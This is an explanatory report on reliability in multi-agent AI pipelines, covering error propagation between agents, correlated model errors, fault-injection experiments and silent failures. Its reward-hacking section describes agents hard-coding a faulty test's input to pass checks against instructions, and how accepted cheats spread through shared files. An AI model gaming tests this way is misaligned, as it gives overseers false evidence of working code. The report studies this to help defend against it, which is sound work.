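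Early on, the claim spreads if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. For this team ρ is 3, so β × ρ is 0.78, well above the δ of 0.10, and the claim spreads. The condition is misleading for a one-way chain. No agent's message ever comes back to it, so ρ is zero and the formula predicts no growth, but an error can still pass from one end of the chain to the other.

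In the first experiment, Xie and colleagues put the claim, an outdated notice about a data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. By the end, every agent relied on it in five of the six frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, a chain. Having a reviewer on the team didn't reliably stop the claim from spreading.

In two frameworks with a central manager, a claim reached all the agents when it started with the manager, but only 10% or 16% of them, depending on the framework, when it started with a worker.

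Agents probably give more weight to their standing instructions than to messages from other agents, so this experiment may exaggerate how easily ordinary mistakes spread. When the researchers inserted a plain false claim as a message instead, it rarely reached the final product. When they added a phrase such as "per company policy", the claim reached the final product in 85% to 100% of tasks in five of the frameworks. A retriever that returns last year's refund policy would introduce an error with the same kind of authority.

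Their defence sits between the agents and splits each message into single claims. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed, then does one of three things:

- It passes on a claim that follows from the confirmed ones.
- It returns a contradictory claim to the sender, with the conflicting evidence, for rewriting.
- It marks any other claim as uncertain. The fastest mode passes these on with a warning, and the strictest mode checks them all against outside evidence.

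When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, 32% of runs ended without the planted error. The fastest mode of the defence raised this to 89% but used about two-thirds more tokens per usable result. The strictest mode reached 94% but used 4.5 times as many tokens as self-review. In a separate test, only about 2% of runs with no defence stayed free of errors. Detecting false claims without blocking them raised this only to 3%.

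A rival defence kept 79% of runs free of the error, but only 11% of runs produced a result that was both error-free and usable, because the defence had mostly stopped the work along with the error. Ranking defences by infection rate alone would have made it look far better than it was. The fastest mode of Xie and colleagues' defence kept 89% of runs free of the error, and 88% of runs produced a result that was both error-free and usable.

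### How a cheat becomes a team habit

Agents can also pick up methods from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. A typical cheat checked for the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

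Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of their teammates' earlier code. A program marked each entry as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The habit forms like this:

1. One agent cheats, and the automatic check accepts its code.
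2. The shared file now shows the cheat as accepted and the honest solutions as rejected.
3. Other agents read the file. It gives them a method that works and a sign that the system approves of it.
4. The check accepts their cheats as well, so the next agents see more examples.

In the teams, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and they had no example of cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With an empty file, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, while 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

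Automatic selection can then reward agents that cheat. Suppose one in ten tasks has a faulty test, and two agents each solve 80% of the rest. The honest agent passes 72% of all tasks, and the cheating agent passes 82% because it also exploits the faulty tests. A router that assigns tasks by pass rate will favor the cheating agent, although it solves no more problems. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026) found that reward hacking can bias routing toward agents that cheat. It can also survive a step that combines several agents' candidate solutions.

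Rejecting the cheat reduced its spread but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) also cheated. That rate is far below 94% but about five times the rate for lone agents. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the faulty test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file would stop the spread.

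A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. A warning in the shared file, rather than in chat, made almost no difference.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid assigned only the first cheater, so other differences between agents may explain part of this gap. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are stronger evidence of copying. In the networks, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It rose to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

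Cheating didn't always carry over to new problems. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. In a separate experiment, where agents continued the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

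Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Because models differed and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, the 94% is not a general rate for AI agents. But testing gpt-5.6-luna alone would have predicted its behavior in a team very poorly. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, so that the label agents see is harder to get by cheating.

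### One leaderboard, one model

Agents can share errors without communicating. If an optimizer fills every role from the same leaderboard, it will tend to choose the same model for all of them. In the online shop, the top-ranked model would write the replies, prepare the refunds and check the drafts.

Suppose Model A writes the shop's drafts, and 10% of them contain a mistake. As a checker, Model A catches 90% of the mistakes that testers plant but only half of its own. Model B catches 80% of both kinds. The local metric for the checking agent is the share of planted mistakes it catches, so A scores higher. But A lets mistakes through in 5% of replies, compared with 2% for B.

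Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated and that were then planted with 150 errors. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may simply have been the better reviewer. A cheap model from another company did no better than Claude Opus 4.6. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't show how well a model catches its own mistakes.

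Choosing different models doesn't guarantee different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random guessing among the wrong options would have produced 33% and 13%.

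Models from the same company or with the same underlying design gave the same wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they had different makers and designs. A team that picks the top few models on a leaderboard may therefore get less variety than it would expect from their names.

Some of this agreement may come from the test questions rather than from similarities between the models. One wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, and if the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will seem to share a mistake. But tempting wrong answers can also cause shared errors in a pipeline. For example, a confusingly worded refund policy could mislead both the writer and the checker.

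Shared errors can also distort the leaderboard. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others without an answer key tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

### What three reviewers are worth

Suppose three reviewers each make the wrong decision on 10% of drafts, and the shop follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

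3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's errors are common to all three. On 5% of drafts, they are all wrong together. On the other 95%, each errs independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, which keeps the total at 10%. The majority is then wrong with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 5.8%.

Voting still helps, but the error rate is about twice what the shop would expect from independent reviewers. Adding reviewers of the same kind could never bring that rate below 5%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for models whose errors are correlated in a different way.

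The two reviewers' errors in this example have a correlation of 0.47, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Recent measurements suggest that correlations between real models are at least this high. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two answers was better. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. The majority vote of three independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

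On a second set of questions, about safety, the three judges averaged 71%, but their majority vote scored 68%. A majority vote can score below the judges' average when two judges are often wrong on the same question and outvote the third.

Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges. For n judges with average error correlation r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families and found that they were worth 2.2 independent judges. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one item if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the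 accuracy lost to correlation.

### Why everyone may choose the same model anyway

Decision-makers acting separately can all come to rely on one algorithm, a monoculture, even if they would all do better with variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can happen when two firms hire from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a shared, more accurate ranking program. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

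In an invented example, one of three candidates is good. A firm's own evaluator ranks that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The shared program does slightly better, ranking the candidate first 65% of the time, second 20% and third 15%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44.0% | 42.25% |
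| Firm uses the program | 47.5% | 42.5% |

The program is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance instead of the 44% it would have had if both had used their own evaluators. If the program wrongly puts another candidate first, the second firm has to rely on the same faulty ranking, whereas an independent evaluator might still have ranked the good candidate first.

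One owner usually controls a whole pipeline and can avoid this trap by choosing components for their combined result, not their separate scores.

Agreement between models is harmful when they agree on mistakes, and the harm depends on the setting. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture in fields such as hiring and lending is less of a problem than critics supposed, and they doubt that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues did find that about 20% of applicants got no interview from any of 20 simulated firms that used randomly chosen language models. But each firm interviewed only its top quarter, so perfect rankings would have led all 20 to reject the same 75%.

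### A mixed team or the best model?

The evidence favours the best single model over a panel more often than the usual argument for diversity suggests. In Kohli's tests, the nine-model panel beat the best judge by 0.2 points on one set of questions and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

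Choosing the top scorers on a leaderboard doesn't reliably produce a good team either. *You're Hired* (2026) compares such teams with the best single model on three benchmarks, using four ways of combining models. The teams scored lower than the single model in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and lower than the average of randomly chosen teams in 6.

Weak members can cancel out the benefit of variety. If a reviewer that errs 5% of the time is joined by two independent reviewers that each err 15% of the time, their majority vote errs only 3.5% of the time. If the two added reviewers each err 25% of the time, the majority vote errs 8.1% of the time, so it is better to use the best reviewer alone.

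Mixing models does sometimes clearly improve results. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), eight agents running different models beat eight agents running the best single model by up to 14.28 points on formal logic. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five much weaker models to six strong ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the other. On the first dataset, the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok still did better than all eleven models together.

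How a pipeline combines answers may explain part of the disagreement. According to *When Agents Disagree* (2026), diversity helps only if the component that picks among the answers is good enough. Picking one answer beat merging several on all 42 of the paper's tasks, and the merged answers lost to a single model more than 80% of the time. This fits the Colombian law result, where at least one model nearly always answered correctly but a majority vote couldn't identify the correct answer.

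A team therefore needs requests with known answers before it can decide. Testing models on them also shows which single model is best, which is not always obvious in advance. Qwen3-32B was Kohli's best judge on one set of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on another. The most useful test set for a checking agent consists of mistakes the current writing model has made, since a good score on other mistakes may be a poor predictor of whether the agent will catch these.

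## Injecting faults into agent pipelines: an experiment with 29,000 runs

Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in a team of agents to see how far it would spread. This technique, called fault injection, lets researchers study a failure without waiting for it to happen. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it on a larger scale in *When Messages Go Wrong*, running teams of agents more than 29,000 times, mostly with lost, late or altered messages. The method comes from cloud computing, where engineers cause faults in services that people are using.

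### Chaos engineering at Netflix

Netflix's Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours. The company publicly documented it in 2011, according to *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025). Because engineers know that any machine may be shut down, they design their services to keep running when one is.

Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, turned this practice into a general method:

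1. Choose a measure of the system's normal output. Netflix counts how many videos users start per second, which follows a predictable daily pattern.
2. Predict that this output will stay normal despite a particular fault.
3. Cause the fault for one group of users and leave a similar group alone. The fault should be one that really happens, such as a crashed server, a slow reply or a surge of requests.
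4. Compare the two groups, looking for evidence against the prediction.

The number of video starts is a system metric. The Netflix engineers also watch processor load and database delays, but these can change without users noticing, so the engineers don't base predictions on them. They prefer to experiment on the live service, since a test copy never behaves exactly like it. They also repeat experiments automatically, because every change to the system makes old results less reliable. Repeating them matters even more when software replaces a pipeline's prompts and models overnight.

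*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes ChAP, the platform that runs Netflix's experiments. In the paper's example, if the service that stores where a viewer stopped watching fails, videos should start from the beginning instead of not starting at all. To test this, ChAP sends 1% of users to a small copy of the servers where every call to this service fails, and another 1% to an identical copy without the fault.

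To limit harm, the experiments run only on weekdays from nine to five, together affect at most 5% of the traffic in a region, and stop early if users suffer too much. They have revealed badly chosen timeouts and services that mattered more than their owners had intended.

Netflix also found that some faults are hard to detect this way. If videos fail only on one rare brand of television, the total number of starts barely changes. Error counts are more sensitive, but a single device that fails repeatedly can inflate the count for its whole group. The engineers therefore had to substantially raise the error threshold for stopping an experiment.

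### Choosing faults by working backwards

If each of 100 services can either work or fail, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to test. In 2015 Peter Alvaro, Joshua Rosen and Joseph Hellerstein proposed lineage-driven fault injection, which starts from a good result and looks for what could have prevented it. They say it chooses "only those failures that could have affected a known good outcome" (quoted in MaisonBisson's *Improving automated fault injection*).

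Suppose a trace of the online shop's assistant, a linked record of everything that served one request, shows a correct reply about refunds. The reply needed the writing model, W. The refund policy was available both from the retriever, R, and from a saved copy, C. The reply therefore depended on

W and (R or C).

Losing W would have prevented the reply, and so would losing both R and C, but losing only R or only C would not. The shop therefore needs to test two of the seven possible combinations of failures. If the assistant still replies correctly without R and C, the new trace should show where it got the policy. The shop can then add that source and work backwards again.

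In *monkeys in lab coats ii*, Alvaro and Andrus report a trial at Netflix that covered about 100 services. The trial found 11 critical bugs in 200 experiments, though that count alone doesn't show how many bugs 200 random experiments would have found.

The method is harder to apply to agents. A trace records what a model's prompt contained, but not which parts the model relied on, and the model may reach the same answer differently in another run. The formula above also covers only missing information. If the retriever returns last year's policy and the saved copy is current, the model has both and may rely on the outdated one.

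### How Zhou and colleagues disrupted messages

Owotogbe (2025), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*, proposed using Netflix's method on teams of agents, but had no experimental results yet. Zhou and colleagues' experiment used 100 tasks from five sets: online shopping, website administration, Reddit, software repair and office work. They ran each task with three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) and three team layouts:

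- In the sequential layout, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision.
- The flat layout has the same chain, but the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent.
- In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor instructs the worker, receives the evidence, checks it and decides.

The researchers injected faults at three points: the request for an action, such as an instruction to the worker; the observation that a tool or website returned; and the evidence handoff, when the worker's findings went to the agent that would check them. They left the initial task message alone because the team might not have started without it.

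The main comparison used five faults at the evidence handoff:

| Fault | What the receiving agent got |
|---|---|
| Non-delivery | Nothing |
| Deadline timeout | A message that missed its deadline |
| Partial content | A readable message without some of the required evidence |
| Semantic corruption | A readable message with a changed meaning |
| Stale replay | An out-of-date message |

A sixth condition dropped the request for an action, and a seventh had no fault. With three repetitions of everything, this made 18,900 runs. The other runs tested missing and corrupted observations, ways of protecting the team, and how network problems appear to an agent.

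A program between sender and receiver introduced each fault. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that the fault had arrived by comparing the original message with the delivered one or by checking the delivery record. They excluded runs that ended before reaching the point chosen for the fault, which left 15,882 of the 16,200 planned faults. Runs without a fault went through the same program, which passed their messages on unchanged, so the program can't explain the difference between runs with and without faults.

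### Why the flat layout survived

Of the 15,882 applied faults, 80.2% ended in task failure. This figure is an average over three layouts, and it depends heavily on which layouts the researchers included. Under faults, the flat layout completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential layout 3.3% and the hierarchical layout 3.2%. Testing only the flat layout would have given a failure rate of 47%.

Some tasks would also have failed without any fault. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated a second measure from runs whose fault-free counterpart had succeeded:

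loss = failures under a fault / all faulted runs with a successful counterpart.

The loss was about 97% in the sequential and hierarchical layouts, and between 37% and 62% in the flat one, depending on the model. The faults themselves therefore caused most of the damage.

The flat layout did better because the evidence had a second path to the deciding agent. When the evidence handoff failed completely, switching from sequential to flat turned 584 failed runs into successes and caused no new failures, raising the success rate by 66.5 percentage points. When the fault affected the request or the observation, before the two paths separated, the layouts' success rates differed by less than one percentage point.

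This is strong evidence for the cause, but the size of the advantage is largely due to the test's design. The second path carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault, and five of the six faults in the main comparison affected the other path. In a real pipeline, the same fault might affect both paths.

Like a second path, another chance to read data can help a pipeline recover from a fault. On the administration tasks, agents read web tables in a loop. Zhou and colleagues dropped one observation in each of 110 DeepSeek runs with the sequential and hierarchical layouts. The agents received another table later in 82 of these runs and succeeded in 74 of those 82. They failed in all 28 runs without a later table. When the evidence handoff failed instead, the loop had already finished, and none of the 110 runs with this fault succeeded.

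Changing the model helped much less than changing the layout. In 1,408 matched cases, switching to the flat layout rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. This makes sense because even a very good model can't use evidence that never reaches it. But the comparison covers only three models, and a more capable one might request missing evidence more often.

### Failures without a warning

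Zhou and colleagues had complete records of fault detection for 8,335 failures, roughly two-thirds of the total. In 20.7% of these, the team carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. The share depended strongly on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures with no immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Partial content | 76.2% |
| Semantic corruption | 26.3% |
| Stale replay | 10.0% |
| Missing request | 2.3% |
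| Missing or late evidence | 0% |

A missing message tends to leave an agent waiting, which other software can notice, but an incomplete message can look normal. In one Reddit run, the verifier accepted evidence that lacked three required fields. The team's final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete. Some of the silent failures may therefore have done no harm to the user, although a company that has to justify its decisions would still care about them.

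The flat layout had far fewer failures than the sequential one, but almost as many silent failures. In a matched set of runs, 94.6% failed with the sequential layout and 32.1% with the flat one, while silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs. More than half of the flat layout's failures were therefore silent. A team that adds backup paths may see far fewer alarms but still send out almost as many unnoticed errors.

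The most harmful fault varied by task. In the flat layout, semantic corruption caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repair runs. Partial content caused 53% of shopping runs and all software repair runs to fail. Results from a coding benchmark are therefore a poor guide to which faults a shopping assistant should be tested for.

### When protection fails

Zhou and colleagues also tried two kinds of protection. One resends lost messages and ignores duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if not. Without protection, 106 runs failed. Resending rescued 72 of these and checking the evidence rescued the other 34, with no overlap. A team that tested only lost messages would have concluded that checking the evidence did not help.

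The two protections together can still fail if the fault also affects the recovery. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded without the protections and with both when the fault was corrupted evidence.

| Where the fault struck | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence handoff only | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| First handoff and recovery messages | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every path to the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

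Asking for a corrupted message again only produces the same message, so the agent has to go back to the original source. If the shop's search index contains only last year's refund policy, searching it again won't help.

Protection can also help when the final results look perfect. In one test of the flat layout, every run succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. Checking the evidence removed these hidden errors, which would have mattered if the second path had also failed.

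### What other tools can break

AgentChaos, a tool by Tan and colleagues, changes the answers that agents receive from their language models. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also alters instructions and redirects messages. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects faults into tool calls and rewords the user's request. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, which marks each injected fault in the trace of the run. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a run with real tools and replays it with one tool response changed.

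| Tool | What it can change | Can it supply plausible but wrong content? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentChaos | Model answers, including requests to tools | Yes, such as an earlier answer replayed |
| MAS-FIRE | Instructions, agents' outputs, message routes | Yes, such as an invented fact |
| ReliabilityBench | Tool responses, wording of requests | Yes, such as stale data |
| llmmas-otel | Messages, tool calls, model calls | Not among its current faults |
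| AgentCheck | Tool responses and descriptions | Yes, such as stale or contradictory data |

AgentCheck comes closest to the shop's problem with old refund pages. In one of its scenarios, a user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure. Three of five agents presented that figure as current, although the tool's response included the year. Retrying helps when a tool has visibly failed. After a timeout, it raised the weakest agent's passes from 3 in 10 scenarios to 10 in 10. Stale data causes no visible failure, and the same agent passed only 3 or 4 in 10 scenarios whatever protection Mazumder and Lia added.

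The other tools also provide some evidence on layout and model choice. With AgentChaos, a pipeline called MapCoder lost about 46 to 49 percentage points on a coding test, while three less linear systems lost 15 to 24. MapCoder was the worst with all four models tried, but the other three systems changed places, so the developers' own figures don't support their claim that the ranking was identical across models.

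In one MAS-FIRE test, Jia and colleagues told a checking agent to trust another agent's work unconditionally, then planted errors in that work. The agents still solved 70.6% of their usual tasks with DeepSeek-V3, but only 6.3% with GPT-5, the stronger model, because GPT-5 followed the instruction and DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it. This is a warning for pipelines where an optimizer writes the checking agent's prompt, since a more obedient model will follow a harmful instruction more faithfully.

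Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one model call in ChatDev by a second and found that runs took 48 seconds longer on average. The median increase was about 14 seconds, so a few very slow runs pulled up the average. Some of the increase may be ordinary variation, because ChatDev can take a different number of steps each time.

### An experiment on the support assistant

Suppose the shop has recently shortened its refund deadline and wants to know what would happen if the retriever began returning last year's page. A small program between the retriever and the other components could swap in the old page for 1% of customers. The old page is well written, arrives on time and causes no error.

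For another 1% of customers, the comparison group, the program records when it would have swapped the page without swapping it. The shop then compares only conversations in which a swap happened or would have happened. It assigns customers to the groups, rather than single messages, so that the same person isn't told two different deadlines.

The shop should work backwards from a correct reply before involving any customers. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the assistant will often fail, because the writing model and the checking agent both rely on the retrieved pages. The shop can easily check this on saved conversations. It could then give the checking agent a second source, such as the deadline stored in the payment system, and test the repaired assistant in the live experiment.

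**Prediction.** The share of refund problems that the assistant resolves correctly will fall by less than five percentage points.

Before each reply or refund goes out, employees compare it with the current policy without knowing which group the customer is in. This check protects customers and provides the score. A language model that judged the replies against the retrieved pages would accept the old deadline. The employees should also count the wrong replies that the checking agent approved, since those are the silent failures.

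If the assistant normally resolves 90% of these problems, the number of conversations needed in each group is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 445.

This gives an 80% chance of confirming the prediction if the old page does no harm, and about a 5% chance of wrongly confirming it if the true drop is five points. With 150 suitable conversations per group each week, the experiment takes three weeks.

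**Stopping rule.** The shop stops the experiment if the group with old pages has 20 more wrong results than the comparison group. If the old pages do no harm, the chance of this happening is less than 3%. If they raise the error rate from 10% to 50%, the experiment will stop after about 50 conversations per group, or two to three days. The shop also stops the experiment immediately if employees miss a wrong refund or customers have to wait more than an hour for the review.

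AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault-injection experiments on agents at least monthly, with written acceptance criteria. The live experiment would barely fit that schedule, but the version with saved conversations could run whenever software replaces a component.

### What fault injection can miss

Testing faults one at a time misses their combinations. AgentChaos has six basic faults, each with four timing patterns, such as occurring once or on every call. For a model's text answers alone, that makes 24 single faults and 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. At three weeks per pair, the shop would need almost 16 years to test them in sequence. Saved conversations and working backwards can shorten the list, but some combinations will remain untested. These can matter, since certain compound faults lowered MapCoder's success rate by up to 86 points.

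Test tasks also differ from live use. ReliabilityBench includes customer support, but its experiments used only five such tasks. Real customers change their minds, send photographs and ask about two orders at once. The share of faults that cause failure also does not measure how often faults occur. If one message in a thousand goes missing and 80% of those losses make the task fail, each message a task needs adds less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure.

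An injected fault may not resemble the real one. Netflix once tested a service by making it return errors, and the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, the directory that other programs use to find the service's servers listed none of them, a kind of failure the experiment had not covered. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted data at the network level, this never caused an agent to accept a corrupted message. The software that handles messages is more likely to alter their meaning than a bad connection is.

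One remedy is to base faults on known kinds of bugs. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) does this with a catalogue server that, for instance, ignores the last search filter and returns a normal-looking list of the wrong items. The researchers wrote five of their eleven fault types only after finishing the design of their protection, so they couldn't tune it to those five.

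## Detecting and locating failures in running pipelines

No set of experiments covers every fault, so a team also has to notice failures while its pipeline is serving users. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe a nine-day failure in a company's pipeline that answered questions from a collection of documents. A scheduled job re-indexed the documents with a new embedding model, but the pipeline kept embedding questions with the old one. As a result, the pipeline gave fluent answers based on irrelevant documents until a user complained.

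An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. To find documents, a retriever compares the question's embedding, a, with each document's embedding, b, often by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The similarity between two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The comparison only makes sense if the same model produced both, because different models represent the same meaning with different vectors. In the company's pipeline, the average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41.

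Every health check still passed, because health checks typically measure each component's speed, errors and uptime, and the mismatch changed none of these. The retriever returns the closest documents it can find, however poor the match, so it still returned the usual number. Both embedding models produce lists of 1,536 numbers by default, so comparing their outputs caused no error. The writing model still received text and wrote an answer from it.

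### Half of the incidents were silent

Paul and Nandy collected 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies that they don't name. They sorted the incidents by where the failure began:

| Group | Share of incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 25% | Outdated or mismatched embeddings |
| Generation | 21% | Invented claims when the retrieved text is poor |
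| Tools | 19% | One slow tool holding up everything else |
| Orchestration (control of the steps) | 19% | Endless retries or loops |
| Integration (data passed between components) | 16% | Wrong conversion between data types |

In 51% of the incidents, the pipeline kept producing wrong outputs that passed its health checks. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The real gap is probably wider, because the collection leaves out silent failures that nobody found. It includes only incidents that users noticed or that alerted an engineer, and only if their cause was documented.

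Two of the paper's anecdotes don't make sense as told. In one, a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when a Python program passed it to a TypeScript program, and a strict equality test then dropped 23% of the results. But both languages use standard double precision, in which these are the same number. The numbers it can represent near 0.85 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, eleven times the supposed difference.

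In the other failure, a pipeline's answer score fell from 0.82 to 0.59, and nobody noticed for eleven days. Paul and Nandy say that rebuilding the index changed the embeddings' normalization, which usually means their length, and that this shifted the cosine similarities. But cosine similarity divides by length, so a change in length alone has no effect on it. Both failures may still have happened, but for reasons other than those reported, for example if the second retriever skipped the division. The 53 company reports are private, so outsiders can't check them.

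### Safeguards between components

Paul and Nandy also tested five safeguards on a pipeline with six components: a router, a retriever, a model that reorders results, a writing model, a tool caller and a program that controls the steps. They injected 23 faults, one for each type of failure in their collection, and ran each 100 times with and without each safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it does | Measured effect | Cost |
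|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops calls to a component after 5 failures in 30 seconds and returns a fallback response | Faults reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 | Under 2 ms, plus 30 seconds of fallback responses each time it trips |
| Quality gate | Scores one component's output before it goes any further | Caught 73% of silent degradation | 120 ms (median) |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory, connections and request limits | Faults affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% | 18% more peak memory |
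| Semantic validator | Checks whether an output makes sense, such as whether a value is in the expected range | Caught 81% of errors that had passed format checks | 80–150 ms |
| Typed interface | Checks the data type of every field passed between components | 92% fewer integration failures | 5–15 ms per handoff |

A circuit breaker that counts errors would not have tripped during the nine-day failure, because the failure produced no errors. Paul and Nandy therefore recommend that breakers also monitor quality. One of their gates would probably have caught the problem, since it required an average similarity of at least 0.62 between the question and the retrieved documents. Their other gate compared the answer with those documents, so an answer that faithfully summarised the wrong documents could have passed.

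Software that replaces the embedding model also has to update the gate's similarity limit in the same change, because different models give typical matches different scores. Otherwise, the gate could reject good results even if the software uses the new model correctly for both questions and documents.

Paul and Nandy report that recovery took 8.4 minutes on average with three or more safeguards, compared with 28.7 with loosely organised monitoring alone. That baseline is weak because many teams already use retries with growing delays, which they didn't include in the comparison. They also chose both the faults and the safeguards, so the results are better evidence about known kinds of failure than about new ones. It is unclear how much one safeguard helps on its own. In their paper, Paul and Nandy write that none addresses more than 40% of failure types, but in their slides for the same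 workshop, they write that none shortens recovery by more than 40%.

### Why most alarms are false

The study reports how many faults the gates caught but not how often they flagged good answers, which matters a great deal when bad answers are rare. Suppose the online shop's assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 1% are bad, and a gate catches 75% of the bad ones but also flags 5% of the good ones.

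| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Good answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 570 | 9,430 | 10,000 |

Only 75 of the 570 alarms are right, or 13%. In general, if p is the share of answers that are bad, c the share of bad answers that the gate catches, and f the share of good answers that it flags, then the share of alarms that are right is

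pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

The shop's gate could flag at most about 0.76% of good answers for half of its alarms to be right. A second gate with the same rates could recheck the flagged answers. If the two gates made independent errors, 69% of the remaining alarms would be right, but together the gates would catch only 56% of the bad answers. Two gates that run on similar models would probably do worse.

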